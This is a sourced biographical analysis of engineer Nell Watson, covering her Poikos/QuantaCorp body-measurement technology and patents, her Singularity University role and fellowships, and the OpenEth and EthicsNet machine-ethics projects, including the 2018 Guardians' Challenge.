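# Nell Watson: from body-measurement founder to AI ethics and standards work

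## Early career and the body-measurement company Poikos, later QuantaCorp

Eleanor "Nell" Watson is an engineer from Northern Ireland who works on ethics and technical standards for artificial intelligence. Her first major project was Poikos, a company she founded in 2010 to measure people's bodies with ordinary cameras. Poikos built machine vision software, which extracts information from images, such as a person's outline. Watson later taught at Singularity University in California, helped start projects on machine ethics (making machines decide in ways that people find morally acceptable), and joined standards groups at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

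| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Watson begins work in IT support |
| 2008 | Lectures at Birmingham International College |
| 2010 | Founds Poikos (some biographies give 2011) |
| 2013 | Graduates from Singularity University |
| 2015 | Co-founds QuantaCorp in Ghent, Belgium, the successor to Poikos; joins the Singularity University faculty |
| 2016 | Joins the IEEE's initiative on ethics in AI; begins to chair EthicsNet, a project on good behaviour for machines |
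| 2020 | Begins consulting for Apple |
| 2022 | Becomes president of the European Responsible Artificial Intelligence Office; Bodidata, an American company, acquires QuantaCorp |
| 2024 | Publishes the book *Taming the Machine* |
| 2025 | Earns a PhD in engineering from the University of Gloucestershire |

Most of these dates come from the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Nell (Eleanor) Watson*, a promotional biography on the website of a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. Much of the published material about Watson is also promotional, and a good deal of it seems to repeat the same text. XPRIZE's *Nell Watson*, a profile by an organisation that runs technology competitions, credits her with having "helped to pioneer Deep Machine Vision" and then mentions fast and accurate measurement from two photos. The Lifeboat Foundation and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, have almost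 the same sentence. Watson or an agent probably supplied the wording, so the three pages count as a single source. Her work at Poikos is easier to check than most careers of this sort, because it is also documented in patents, a mathematicians' report and a set of Belgian company accounts.

The biographies are almost the only source for the years before the company. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Watson earned a computer technician's certificate in 2002, worked in IT support and web administration until about 2007, and began lecturing to postgraduates in Birmingham in 2008. A diploma in business IT followed in 2009, along with some short business roles, including one at a firm called GRAFFITI4HIRE. This firm is apparently the "successful Graffiti arts company" that Watson co-founded, according to the London Speaker Bureau's *Nell Watson*.

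### Why Poikos began

Watson wanted clothes made to individual measurements. Manufacturers call this mass customisation, which means making goods to each buyer's specification at close to the price of mass production. In the 2013 talk *3D Body Measurement on a Smartphone*, Watson recalled repeatedly running into the same obstacle: nobody could configure a garment without the customer's measurements, and those were hard to get. Measuring with a tape requires a second person who knows how to use it, while body scanning requires special equipment that the customer usually has to travel to.

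The Romford Recorder, a local newspaper, reported (apparently in late 2011) that Poikos had won a £35,000 prize from an engineering centre in Rainham, east London, which came with free office space for a staff of three. Watson told the paper that the technology removed "a major obstacle in the way of mass customisation". Poikos also had a more modest aim, to help online shoppers choose among existing sizes. Startups' *78. Poikos* (2012), an entry in a British list of new companies, traces the company's origin to this aim and adds that it had since turned towards medicine as well. According to the entry, Poikos's clients were to pass the service on to Tesco, Marks & Spencer, ASDA and the Mayo Clinic, but the product had not yet launched.

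### How the system measured a body in 2012

The clearest account of Poikos's method comes from outside the company. In April 2012, David Evans presented two technical problems for Poikos at a study group in Norwich, a five-day meeting where mathematicians work on problems brought by companies. *Determining An Individual's 3-Dimensional Body Shape From Two 2-Dimensional Photographic Images* (Patel, Brett and colleagues, 2012), the write-up of that work, begins with the existing system, which Poikos called MeasureCam.

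The user typed in their height, put on close-fitting clothes, stood about 3 m from a webcam or phone, and posed for one photograph from the front and one from the side. The software then separated the person from the room, a step known as segmentation. Poikos had used a collection of manually checked images to work out the probability that each pixel in the frame belonged to the person. Drawn as a picture, these probabilities form a blurry white figure on a dark background. The software took the pixels that almost certainly showed the person and grouped their colours into clusters, which roughly indicated what the person was wearing. It combined those colours with edge detection, which finds places where the image changes sharply, and smoothed the result into a silhouette.

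The software then built a 3D model by comparing the two silhouettes with known 3D bodies and adjusting the nearest match to fit. The patent, *Body Measurement* (Watson and Evans, 2020), explains the adjustment using an average body and a set of "Body Vectors", each of which is one way real bodies differ from the average. Watson and Evans derive the vectors from a database of body scans with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for finding the main directions of variation in data. One person might be the average body plus 60% of the first vector, minus 12% of the second, plus 18% of the third.

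To find those percentages, the computer draws the silhouette of a trial body and scores it against the photograph:

$$\text{mismatch} = \sum_x |P(x) - S(x)|$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability that pixel $x$ belongs to the person, and $S(x)$ is 1 if the trial silhouette covers that pixel and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score means a better fit. For example, if three pixels have probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, a trial body that covers the first two scores 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6. A thinner one that covers only the first scores 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.8, so the fuller body fits better. The software changes the camera position, the pose and the body shape a little at a time, and keeps the changes that lower the score. In one sequence that Watson and Evans suggest, it settles the camera and pose first, then the first five Body Vectors, then the first fifteen.

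This method gives the body's shape but not its size, because a tall person far from the camera and a short person close to it can have the same outline. Watson (2012) had described this as an open problem at an Oxford workshop in February 2012. Every body model came out one unit high, and Poikos wanted a way to scale it without placing a marker in the picture. The simple solution is to scale the model using the height the user types in. If the model's waist measures 0.48 units around and the user is 175 cm tall, the waist is 84 cm.

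### Straightening the picture

Lens distortion was one of the two difficulties that Evans took to Norwich. Cheap wide-angle lenses produce barrel distortion, in which straight lines bow outwards and the edges of a body shift with them. The study group used a common model of the effect, cut to its first term:

$$r_d = r(1 + k_1 r^2)$$

In this formula, $r$ is a point's distance from the centre of the image as a perfect lens would show it, $r_d$ is its distance in the actual photograph, and $k_1$ is a number that depends on the lens. With $k_1 = -0.01$, a point at $r = 2$ appears at $2 \times (1 - 0.04) = 1.92$. Points further out move by a larger share of their distance, which bends straight lines. For example, a vertical door frame two units to the right of the centre appears 1.92 units to the right at the centre's height, but only 1.84 units two units higher up.

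Engineers normally find $k_1$ by photographing a grid whose true shape they know. Poikos could hardly ask shoppers to do that. Most rooms do contain door frames and skirting boards, though, and Poikos could already pick out lines that were probably straight in reality. The study group therefore looked for the value of $k_1$ that would make those lines straight again. For this they needed the formula in reverse, and they used an approximation that holds when the distortion is small:

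$$r \approx \frac{r_d}{1 + k_1 r_d^2}$$

For the point at 1.92 this gives $1.92 / 0.963$, or about 1.99, against a true value of 2.

Patel and colleagues tried two ways of searching. The quick method, which has only one unknown, starts with a guess for $k_1$. It corrects the two end points of a bent line, joins them with a straight line, measures how far the other corrected points lie from it, and then adjusts the guess. The more formal method searches for $k_1$ and the true end points of every line together. In a test on two artificial lines bent with $k_1 = -0.01$, the quick method took 0.6 seconds and came within 1.7% of the right value. The formal method, which started from the quick method's answer, took 1.8 seconds in total and was off by 8%, probably because it settled on a solution that was better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

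The study group recommended the quick method but noted that they had run only a few tests. The method can't estimate $k_1$ from a line through the centre of the image, because such a line stays straight however much the lens distorts the image. The study group did this work, and neither Watson nor Evans is among the report's listed contributors.

Segmentation was the other difficulty, and the existing software did it poorly. Shadows and clutter around the person left stray patches in the silhouette, and a blue sofa behind a blue shirt could end up as part of the body. The group tried a filter that smooths an image while keeping its edges sharp, followed by a published algorithm called segmentation by weighted aggregation, which merges similar neighbouring pixels into larger and larger regions. This method roughly matched the Poikos software on one test picture and beat it on another, and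 both did badly on a third. The patent that Watson and Evans later obtained includes both techniques among its options, but other researchers had published them years before.

### Accuracy

In the 2013 talk, Watson said the pictures took about 10 seconds and the processing five, with accuracy "around the body of about eight millimeters". It isn't clear whether that figure is an average error or a worst case, or which measurements it covers. Watson also said the system could see the body under a dress, whereas the 2012 instructions were to wear close-fitting clothes.

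No independent test of Poikos or QuantaCorp has been found, so the eight-millimetre figure remains the founder's own. It warrants some caution because the system scales every measurement by the height the user enters. If a person who is 175 cm tall enters 177 cm, the system adds about a centimetre to an 84 cm waist, which is already more than eight millimetres.

A proper test would measure the same people with the app and with a tape. *Evaluation of automated anthropometrics produced by smartphone-based machine learning* did this for several phone apps and found their waist and hip measurements close enough to the tape to count as equivalent. But the apps put waists slightly too low and hips slightly too high, and together these errors made the waist-to-hip ratio inaccurate. A single accuracy figure would hide this problem, which matters for the medical uses Watson had begun to propose.

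### The patent and the prize

The patent is the strongest evidence of what Watson contributed. *Body measurement* (Watson and Evans, 2014), US patent 8842906, lists Watson and Evans as its two inventors. They applied for it on 8 August 2012, and the US patent office granted it to Poikos on 23 September 2014. Some biographies credit the technology to Watson and omit Evans. The documents don't show how the two divided the work, though Evans presented the technical problem at Norwich and Watson presented those at Oxford.

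Patenton's *Body Measurement* (2017) lists a Russian patent, number 2635226, under the same two names, spelled "Uotson Eleanor" and "Evans Devid". The European Patent Office's *Body Measurement* (2015) places it in the same patent family as the American patent, meaning that both protect the same invention. The whole family goes back to a British application of 25 May 2012. It also has members in Brazil, China, Israel and Japan, and a European patent granted in February 2020, by which time QuantaCorp was the owner.

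Watson and Evans patented a particular sequence of steps in which the computer combines several segmentation methods, weights them where they disagree, and fits a 3D body to the result. The patent shows that examiners found something new in the claims, but not that the product measured accurately or that nobody had tried anything similar. Watson and Evans cite a 2010 doctoral thesis by Alexandru Balan on recovering detailed human shape from images.

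In October 2012 Poikos won the startup competition at the Pioneers Festival in Vienna and its €25,000 prize. Critical Distance's blog post *Poikos Takes Vienna by Storm* (2012) quotes a TechCrunch report of the win. The blogger had been helping Watson with the company's story, but one of the festival's founders also named Poikos as the previous year's winner in an interview, Robohub's *Pioneers kickstarts the start-up scene with a hands-on celebration of innovation* (2013). The investment fund Seedcamp had advertised the same sum beforehand, with no obligations attached, in *Pioneers Festival Startup Challenge* (2012).

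A profile on the recruitment site Wellfound lists a first investment round of $200,000 in January 2013. That August, according to API Evangelist (2013), Poikos launched an interface that let other companies' apps and websites use its measuring system, by then called FlixFit. Watson was preparing a crowdfunding campaign that autumn.

### From Poikos to QuantaCorp and Bodidata

Biographies disagree about when Poikos was founded and whether Watson founded it alone. The Lifeboat Foundation says Watson co-founded it in 2011, while the Foresight Institute's *Machine Ethics* gives the same year but calls Watson the founder. The better date is 2010, because Startups gave July 2010 when the company was still young and API Evangelist gave 2010 a year later. Startups and the Romford Recorder both name only Watson as founder, and in the 2013 talk Watson described Poikos as a company "which I founded".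 Wellfound lists Evans and the technologist Anish Mohammed with the company, but that isn't evidence that either founded it. The term "co-founder" probably comes from Watson's role at the successor company, since GOTO's conference biography, *Nell Watson*, calls Watson the founder of Poikos and a co-founder of QuantaCorp.

QuantaCorp is a separate Belgian company, established on 2 April 2015 according to Companyweb's *Information about QuantaCorp*, which draws on company filings. It still used two photographs but aimed at a narrower market. In its app description, QuantaCorp offered a quick way to measure a group of people who need garments in the right size, as an employer ordering uniforms might. An optional depth sensor could improve the pictures. This is closer to the size-picking service in the Startups entry than to the made-to-measure clothing that Watson had set out to enable.

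On 25 July 2022 Bodidata (2022), a Florida company that sells clothing-size technology, announced "the acquisition and integration of QuantaCorp NV". The Lifeboat Foundation's phrase, "merged with BodiData", is imprecise, because Bodidata bought QuantaCorp and combined the two brands, but QuantaCorp survived as a legal entity and now trades as Bodidata Europe. The announcement quotes three Bodidata executives and doesn't mention Watson. It calls QuantaCorp's system "popular" and credits the deal with giving Bodidata a dominant position in Europe. The accounts on Companyweb suggest a smaller business, with between three and four employees in every year from 2021 to 2024 and a loss each year, from about €630,000 in 2021 to €87,000 in 2024.

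### "Deep Machine Vision"

The remaining claim is that Watson "helped to pioneer Deep Machine Vision". "Deep" most naturally refers to deep learning, in which a neural network with many layers learns from examples how to get from an image to an answer, without a programmer specifying the steps. GOTO's biography makes this connection explicitly, crediting the patented system with "sophisticated deep learning technologies".

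At Oxford, Watson said the 2012 system made its first pass at finding the person with a Gaussian mixture model, a statistical method that treats the colours in a picture as a few overlapping clusters. Patel and colleagues describe colour clustering, edge detection and a nearest-match search, and Watson and Evans add principal component analysis and step-by-step fitting. Several of these methods learn from data, so the London Speaker Bureau's phrase "machine learning-driven" is fair, though none of them is a neural network.

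For comparison, *Human Body Measurement Estimation with Adversarial Augmentation* (2022) did use deep learning on almost the same task. Its network predicts measurements directly from two silhouettes, a height and a weight, without searching a library of bodies. The paper also introduced a public dataset of silhouettes and 14 measurements for each of 2,505 people, because so few datasets paired images with real people's measurements.

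The evidence indicates that Watson and Evans were early in turning two ordinary photographs into a body-measurement product, using machine vision methods that came before deep learning. QuantaCorp may well have adopted neural networks after 2015, as many machine vision companies did. The wording of the European patent, granted in 2020, doesn't rule this out, because an applicant can't add new methods to a patent after filing. But no technical document dates the change or describes what the network did.

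## Teaching at Singularity University, writing and professional fellowships

In the summer of 2013, while running the three-year-old company Poikos, Watson took a ten-week course at Singularity University in California, and began teaching there two years later.

### What Singularity University is

The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008. Diamandis got the idea from reading Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, according to Scientific American's *Singularity University*. The "singularity" is Kurzweil's name for a future point at which technology advances so fast that it changes human life irreversibly. NASA leased the university space at its Ames research centre and at first also named the centre's director, Pete Worden, as a founder (NASA, 2009). It later issued a correction saying that Worden had hosted the founding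 conference and given advice but had no part in running the university.

The first summer programme lasted nine weeks and cost $25,000. It covered ten fields, including nanotechnology, medicine, artificial intelligence, law and finance. What connects them is the idea of "exponential" technologies, whose performance multiplies by the same factor at regular intervals, as the computing power that a dollar buys has done for decades. Singularity University's *Education for exponential times* credits Kurzweil with working out that the next 100 years will hold "20,000 years of technological change". One way to get a figure of that size is to suppose that the pace of change doubles every ten years, and to count each decade at the pace it ends with:

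$$10 \times (2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 1024) = 20{,}460$$

If the pace doubles every 20 years instead, the same calculation gives 1,240. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed doubling time, and there is no agreed way to measure a "year" of technological change.

Singularity University doesn't award degrees. According to its *Does Singularity offer degrees and accreditation?*, people who finish its Executive Program receive a transcript and a certificate of completion, and anyone who wants academic credit has to ask their own university for it. Biographies describe Watson as having "graduated" from Singularity in 2013, which means that she completed a course. Her doctorate came from the University of Gloucestershire.

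Singularity University began as a non-profit and became a for-profit company in 2013. It now describes its business as executive education. Its main offerings are a five-day programme in Silicon Valley, custom courses for companies, and a three-day course on biotechnology. It reports more than 15,000 alumni and says it has "inspired over 200,000 leaders", which presumably includes people who only attended a talk or event.

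### From student to fellow

Watson took the Graduate Studies Program, the long summer course that in 2013 ran from 15 June to 25 August and had 80 places. TMCnet's *Singularity University Issues Final Call for Applications to 2013 Summer Graduates Studies* (2012), a press release from Singularity, advertised a broad survey of new technologies and introductions to successful entrepreneurs. Participants also worked in teams on projects meant to improve the lives of a billion people within a decade. The biographies don't name Watson's project.

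Watson attended on a full scholarship, according to Webit's *CEEDS'15 in 60 seconds*, an interview published ahead of a 2015 conference. Singularity planned at least 28 such scholarships for the 80 places in Watson's year: 20 for the winners of competitions it held around the world, two for "outstanding women", and three each for applicants from Africa and Asia. By then, more than two-thirds of all participants had received a full or partial scholarship. It isn't clear which scholarship Watson held.

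According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Watson accepted an invitation in 2015 to teach at Singularity as an adjunct in AI and robotics. The Foresight Institute and the NEXT conference instead list her as "Associate Faculty", and the 2018 SXSW festival programme lists her as "AI & Robotics Faculty Member". At an ordinary university, an adjunct teaches particular courses part-time and has no permanent post. Singularity's 2012 press release distinguished a core faculty from outside practitioners who served as guest lecturers, mentors and advisers, and an adjunct was probably closer to the second group.

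The present arrangement is better documented. Singularity "doesn't have a traditional faculty", according to Singularity University's *Who teaches at Singularity?* Its staff plan each programme and pick someone from a pool of more than 200 outside experts to lead each session. Event organisers can hire the same experts through Singularity's speaker bureau. A place in the pool is good evidence that Singularity values someone as a speaker on a subject, but it isn't the academic appointment that "faculty" suggests, with research to publish and students to examine.

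The 2024 fellowship is a further distinction within this pool. Singularity University's *Singularity Experts* confirms the title, listing Watson as "Singularity Fellow: Ethics", but the date comes from her own biographies. The list has ten fellows, each with a different subject. Fellows speak at events, help to bring in other experts and do some unpaid work. Singularity says it chooses them for "exceptional contributions" to their fields, but doesn't explain how it judges this.

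### Lectures

The Lifeboat Foundation lists Watson's main subjects at Singularity as machine intelligence, relations between humans and machines, and the future of human society. There is no published syllabus, but in *Who Is Nell Watson?* Watson describes about ten talks she offers to event organisers. One is a practical introduction to AI for businesses, with the main terms, a timeline, and a short course in using it. Another, on AI and the perception of reality, presents a scenario in which people are targeted for political reasons and start to experience strange "glitches" in the systems around them. They can't prove that anyone is responsible, because an algorithm can treat a person badly without anyone visibly deciding that it should. A more recent talk covers agentic AI, meaning systems that take many steps towards a goal with little supervision, and how people can keep meaningful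 control over them.

Watson has been interested for at least a decade in the power of machines to influence people, but her emphasis has changed. In the Webit interview she was mostly hopeful about it, and saw the question of the coming age as "how can machines help me be a better person?" She described captology, the psychologist BJ Fogg's term for the study of computers as persuasive technology, and imagined a digital coach that would help people to exercise, work and even behave better. She said Poikos could be such a coach because it could show users a slimmer version of their own bodies as a target.

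In a later podcast, Singularity University's *Nell Watson on How AI Is Already Rewiring Us*, Watson treats the same power as the main danger. She expects AI to become a "supernormal stimulus", an exaggerated version of something people naturally respond to that attracts them more strongly than the real thing. Sweets have this effect on people, whose taste for sugar evolved with fruit. An AI companion that is always available and attentive could do the same to the wish for company, and might come to influence a child more than other people do. Watson still hopes that AI can make people better, but she now argues that designers have to plan for ethics from the start, much as aviation and food standards do for safety.

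### Courseware and books

Since 2016 Watson has also made courses for O'Reilly Media, an American publisher of technical books and training. The GOTO conference calls them "video coursebooks". The Lifeboat Foundation describes them as engineering courses on deep learning and other AI topics, and mentions one title, *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs)*. A convolutional network is a neural network often used on images. It slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the picture, and at each position multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. For example, suppose a filter with the numbers −1 and 1 slides across three pixels with brightness 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. It gives 0 at the first pair and 0.8 at the second, so it responds to the edge where the picture becomes brighter. The network learns the filters from examples, and later layers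 combine edges into shapes and objects.

The courses covered deep learning, which the 2012 Poikos system did not use, so they are better evidence that Watson worked with these methods than the early patent is. However, explaining these methods does not show that Watson invented any of them, and the biographies do not include enrollment figures for the courses.

*Taming the Machine: Ethically Harness the Power of AI* (2024) is Watson's main book. In it, she argues that AI can be very useful to organisations but carries serious risks, which people can reduce by addressing them early and deliberately. In her summary, Watson promises practical advice on protecting sensitive data, leadership that relies on algorithms, and cybersecurity, and warns of harm to morale and social harmony. The Lifeboat Foundation also lists bias, privacy and transparency among the book's topics, and says Watson looks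 to carefully designed policy to limit the risks. An extract on Built In, a technology website, covers how generative AI is advancing robotics. The choice of topics suggests that Watson wrote mainly for managers and other non-specialists who have to decide how to use AI. She also made a short animated film that introduces the book's main themes.

Watson has since co-written *Safer Agentic AI* (2026). Her other writing includes guest articles for Fast Company and Big Think, and two short philosophy books, one for business leaders and one for children. She also worked on scripts, robot design and the fictional world of *Sunny*, a science fiction series for Apple.

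### Two explanations for the turn to ethics

In the first explanation, Watson came to ethics through teaching. Coursera's *Eleanor 'Nell' Watson* and the Atlantic Council's *Eleanor "Nell" Watson* both say that Watson realised the importance of human rights, ethics and safety in AI while teaching at Singularity and writing courses for O'Reilly, but their wording is almost identical, so they again count as a single source.

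The dates are barely consistent with this account. Watson began teaching in 2015 and making courses in 2016, and by the end of 2016 she had joined the IEEE's ethics initiative and begun to chair EthicsNet. The Webit interview gives the account some support. Watson said in it that machines can view people in ways that are "perfectly objective". Few people who work on AI ethics would claim this, because a system that learns from biased data tends to repeat the bias. In her later book, she treats bias as one of AI's main problems. Her view evidently changed after 2015, and teaching the subject may well have caused the change.

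On her website, Watson traces her engineering career to her childhood, when her father, who worked on rocket guidance, taught her engineering principles. She links her interest in ethics to Thomas Andrews, who designed the Titanic in Belfast, her home town. She says, without giving a source, that Andrews listened to the stokers, the men who fed coal to a ship's boilers, and made expensive changes so that they had plenty of water to wash with after work, and that they threw a party to thank him. Andrews later died on the Titanic, as did the 35 engineers who worked to keep the ship afloat for longer. Watson concluded that engineers should consider people who are affected by a project but have little say in it.

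The two explanations are compatible, because a long-standing concern for overlooked people could easily have become a concern about AI once Watson was teaching it. The history of Poikos also offers evidence that she had that concern before she joined Singularity's faculty. In the Webit interview, Watson said that she had originally wanted to help workers in Asian sweatshops. She reasoned that if customers could order clothes in their exact measurements, the same workers could use their skills to make more valuable goods and earn more as independent contractors. Like the other motives, this one comes from Watson looking back, but she gave it in 2015, before she took up the ethics projects it might seem to explain.

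### Professional grades

Watson's name is often followed by a long string of post-nominal letters. SXSW listed five sets in 2018: FBCS, FIAP, FRSA, FRSS and CITP. The Lifeboat Foundation now lists ten, not counting the PhD. Most begin with an F for "fellow", but they stand for quite different things.

FBCS means Fellow of BCS, the United Kingdom's professional body for computing, formerly called the British Computer Society. BCS judges applicants on their body of work, impact on the profession and reputation, and requires written evidence on four points, with at least one from each area. It also asks for at least five years of work in IT and one or two supporters who can confirm the applicant's experience (*Fellow application guidance*, 2022). According to BCS, applying costs £560 and membership costs £252 a year. Watson held the fellowship by 2018, before BCS issued this guidance, so the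 requirements may have been different when she applied. Under the current requirements, the grade shows that BCS has accepted evidence of a substantial career in computing, but applicants don't need particular expertise in ethics.

CITP, or Chartered IT Professional, is more of a test of competence. BCS's *CITP standard* requires evidence of deep and broad technical knowledge, leadership and the ability to solve complex problems. Holders are also expected to consider the ethical implications of their work. The title expires unless they keep paying their subscriptions and pass a new check every three years, according to BCS's *Chartered IT Professional (CITP)*. The biographies don't give the date of Watson's last check, so they can't establish that the title is current. BCS has a public register, but holders choose whether to appear in it, so a missing name wouldn't prove that a title had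 lapsed.

### Learned societies and programme appointments

The letters FRSS, FRSA and FLS stand for fellowships of the Royal Statistical Society, the Royal Society of Arts and the Linnean Society, a natural history society. The Royal Statistical Society and the Linnean Society are open to people interested in their subjects and call their ordinary members fellows. The Royal Society of Arts admits people who support its social aims, by application or nomination. These fellowships are very different from those of the Royal Society, which elects a small number of scientists each year for their research. Watson's three fellowships show wide interests and a willingness to join in, but they aren't evidence of research in statistics or biology. The Royal Statistical Society has a separate title, Chartered Statistician, for people whose professional competence it has assessed, and Watson's biographies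 don't list it.

Other fellowships are appointments to a programme. The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, made Watson a fellow in machine ethics in 2017. This is evidence that an outside organisation associated her with the subject by then. The institute's page gives only a biography and does not describe what she did as a fellow.

Watson's position at the Atlantic Council is less certain. The Lifeboat Foundation calls her a "Senior Fellow" there, as does a biography on the website of the Council for Inclusive Capitalism, a business group. The Atlantic Council's own page lists her as an "Action Council Member" and doesn't mention a senior fellowship. She may have held both positions at different times.

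## OpenEth and EthicsNet: collecting examples of good behaviour for machines

Watson worked on machine ethics mainly through two non-profits she co-founded, OpenEth and EthicsNet. Both set out to collect moral knowledge from the public and put it in a form machines could use. Machine ethics was already an established subject. According to *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson started it as a research programme around 2000.

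### Rules or examples

One way to give a machine morals is to write them as rules. A household robot might have the rule "never enter a bedroom without permission". Anyone can read this rule and check whether the robot followed it. But if someone falls in the bedroom and can't answer, the robot should go in, so the programmer adds an exception for emergencies and then has to define an emergency.

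The alternative is to give the machine many examples of good and bad conduct and let a learning algorithm find what separates them. The algorithm can learn exceptions that nobody thought to list, but it can also learn mistakes and prejudices from the examples, and it is hard to tell exactly what it has learned.

The project website *Machine Ethics* describes an approach that combines the two. Researchers start from cases where people agree on the right action, identify which features mattered, and derive a principle for balancing duties that conflict. To take an invented example, most people would want a care robot to accept a patient's refusal of a vitamin pill, but to call a doctor if the patient refused essential heart medicine. In both cases, respecting the patient's choice conflicts with preventing harm. People's different judgments about them suggest that the robot should call for help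 only when the likely harm is serious.

Researchers in machine ethics mostly used logic-based methods in the early 2000s, as Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan explain in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* (2026). More recently, many have turned to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards. Watson's projects also moved from explicit analysis towards learning.

### OpenEth

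OpenEth was a Berlin non-profit that wanted to build a "map of the space of ethics" with help from the public, according to XPRIZE's *OpenEth*. Both people and machines were meant to read the map and use it to make better decisions. OpenEth entered the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a competition for AI projects that address large social problems. The competition is named after IBM's AI system, not Nell Watson.

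The Foresight Institute says Watson co-founded OpenEth, which it calls an "ethical explication engine" for collecting "ethical heuristics". Explicating means spelling out what people usually leave unsaid, and a heuristic is a rule of thumb. OpenEth was apparently meant to state the reasons for judgements that people make without much thought, in a form that software could process.

Neither description names the other founders or includes a sample entry from the map. It is unclear how contributors would have recorded a situation and, more importantly, how OpenEth would have handled disagreements between them. XPRIZE's page doesn't give OpenEth's result in the competition.

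OpenEth probably became EthicsNet. Watson still represented OpenEth in October 2017, in the podcast episode *Robot Ethics with Nell Watson*. By June 2018, EthicsNet (2018) had repeated OpenEth's mission statement almost word for word in a press release, including the aim of "seeding a framework for analysis of various ethical situations". The Foresight Institute's biography of Watson had described OpenEth with a phrase about ethical heuristics, and *Nell Watson*, a profile by the radio network VoiceAmerica, uses the same phrase for EthicsNet.

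The shared wording is good evidence that the work continued under a new name, though it doesn't show whether the organisation was the same. The Lifeboat Foundation says that Watson has chaired EthicsNet since 2016, but she was using the OpenEth name in 2017, so 2016 may be when OpenEth began.

### The comparison with ImageNet

EthicsNet had a more definite plan than OpenEth. Its goal was to build a public dataset of prosocial behaviour, meaning conduct that helps or considers others, modelled on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures. Researchers used ImageNet to train machine vision systems and to compare their methods by testing them on the same pictures. In *How would you teach AI to be kind?*, Watson argued that machine ethics lacked an equivalent and that without one, discussion would remain "purely academic".

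In August 2018 Watson told Irish Tech News, in *Nell Watson on Artificial and Ethical Intelligence*, that many of the algorithms behind recent progress in AI dated from the 1980s and became useful only once there was enough data to train them. She compared a machine without data to a person with an IQ of 150 who has spent their whole life in one room. Her account is fair for image recognition, although faster chips also mattered.

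The dataset was meant to teach machines to behave about as well as "a well-raised young human child or friendly dog". Most examples would show good behaviour, with some bad ones for contrast. In GOTO's *Machine Ethics, Artificial Intelligence & Humanity with Nell Watson & Priyanka Vergadia* (2021), an interview recorded before the pandemic, Watson said that people learn morality less from lessons at school than from things like Saturday morning cartoons, where they can see who the heroes and villains are and infer why.

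This was a sensible target. Dennis and colleagues complain that machine ethics has concentrated on dilemmas, such as whether Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, may break into Carla's house to take hers. Most people considering buying a household robot have a simpler question, such as whether it would stop a child from falling down the stairs. A machine with the manners of a well-raised child would at least begin to have this kind of competence.

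The comparison with ImageNet is weaker for labels. Nearly everyone would call a clear photograph of a cat a cat. Even so, LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, cite an average labelling error of 3.3% across several popular datasets, including ImageNet. At that rate, about 460,000 of ImageNet's 14 million pictures would have the wrong label. Researchers can find and correct these errors because there is a right answer. But if two people disagree about whether a guest should refuse a second helping, perhaps neither is wrong, because the polite answer depends on where the dinner is. A dataset could record where each judgement comes from, but the machine would then have to work out whose customs apply.

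### The Guardians' Challenge

Watson and EthicsNet openly said they didn't know how to build the dataset. Several possible approaches might not work, so in summer 2018 they asked the public for ideas before spending more money. Their contest, the EthicsNet Guardians' Challenge, ran for eight weeks and offered up to $10,000, divided among as many as five winners. Entrants needed no qualifications but had to release their ideas under an open licence. The judges, who included specialists in AI, philosophy and cognitive science, scored each proposal out of 100.

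| Criterion | Points | What the judges considered |
|---|---|---|
| Viability | 30 | Whether the idea would work, at a cost a small non-profit could manage |
| Innovation | 20 | How it differed from existing solutions |
| Quality | 20 | Whether the reasoning and assumptions were sound |
| Implementation | 20 | Whether there was a practical plan, with resources and timing |
| Cultural inclusion | 10 | Whether it considered the needs of several cultures |

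Half of the points were for practicality. An entry that considered only one culture could still score 90, which is odd for a project meant to collect social norms from around the world.

The challenge page lists the 176 teams that signed up. Three days before the deadline, Watson reported that "almost 20 teams" had submitted a proposal, or about one in nine. More probably arrived in the last three days, as often happens in competitions. Watson also mentioned a fault that had made it hard for early entrants to upload documents. The number of serious proposals was therefore probably in the tens.

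On 2 September 2018 Watson announced the winners. G Gordon Worley came first, followed by Ovidiu Dobre, Wu Steven and Adam Bostock, with SK Lim as "Honorable Contender". All five shared the prize money, in descending amounts.

### Worley's objection

In the winning entry, Worley accepted that AI systems need to learn human values but doubted the competition's premise that they could learn these from a fixed collection of examples, as they learn to recognise objects.

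Worley starts with how people and other animals learn norms. A child does something, sees how others react, and adjusts. What it can learn also depends on its stage of development. Parents tell a small child always to hold hands when crossing the road and never to hit anyone, and leave exceptions, such as self-defence, for later. Worley drew on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that moral reasoning develops in stages as a person's understanding of the world becomes more complex. Worley saw no special reason to expect AI to be different. If it isn't, an AI system needs situations in which it can act and be corrected, at a level that suits what it already understands.

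Worley therefore proposed turning EthicsNet into a feedback channel inside products that people already use, such as Siri or Alexa. Suppose a user asks an assistant to arrange a meeting, and it sends a curt message to a colleague at midnight. The user gets the meeting but tells the assistant that the message was rude and badly timed. The assistant learns a norm about messages while doing a task the user wanted done. Worley thought this was important because people also learn most norms while doing something else.

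Worley also described the difficulties. EthicsNet would need large AI companies as partners and would have to fit its system into products it didn't control. Learning would be slow, because people can only give feedback at human speed. The assistant would also have to signal how much it understood, so that users would know whether to correct it like a child or like an adult. Users from different cultures would give conflicting corrections, which he treated as an open question in ethics that EthicsNet might help researchers study. His plan was a surprising winner because it depended on big companies and long development, while the rules gave 30 points for viability and asked for costs that a small non-profit could manage.

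Worley also assumed that the AI would already want to learn norms, as children do, and left out of his proposal how to build that motivation, which is arguably the hardest part. Another problem is that a user's feedback shows what the user likes, which may not be good for anyone else. For example, someone who asks an assistant to write a dishonest reference for a friend may be pleased with the result.

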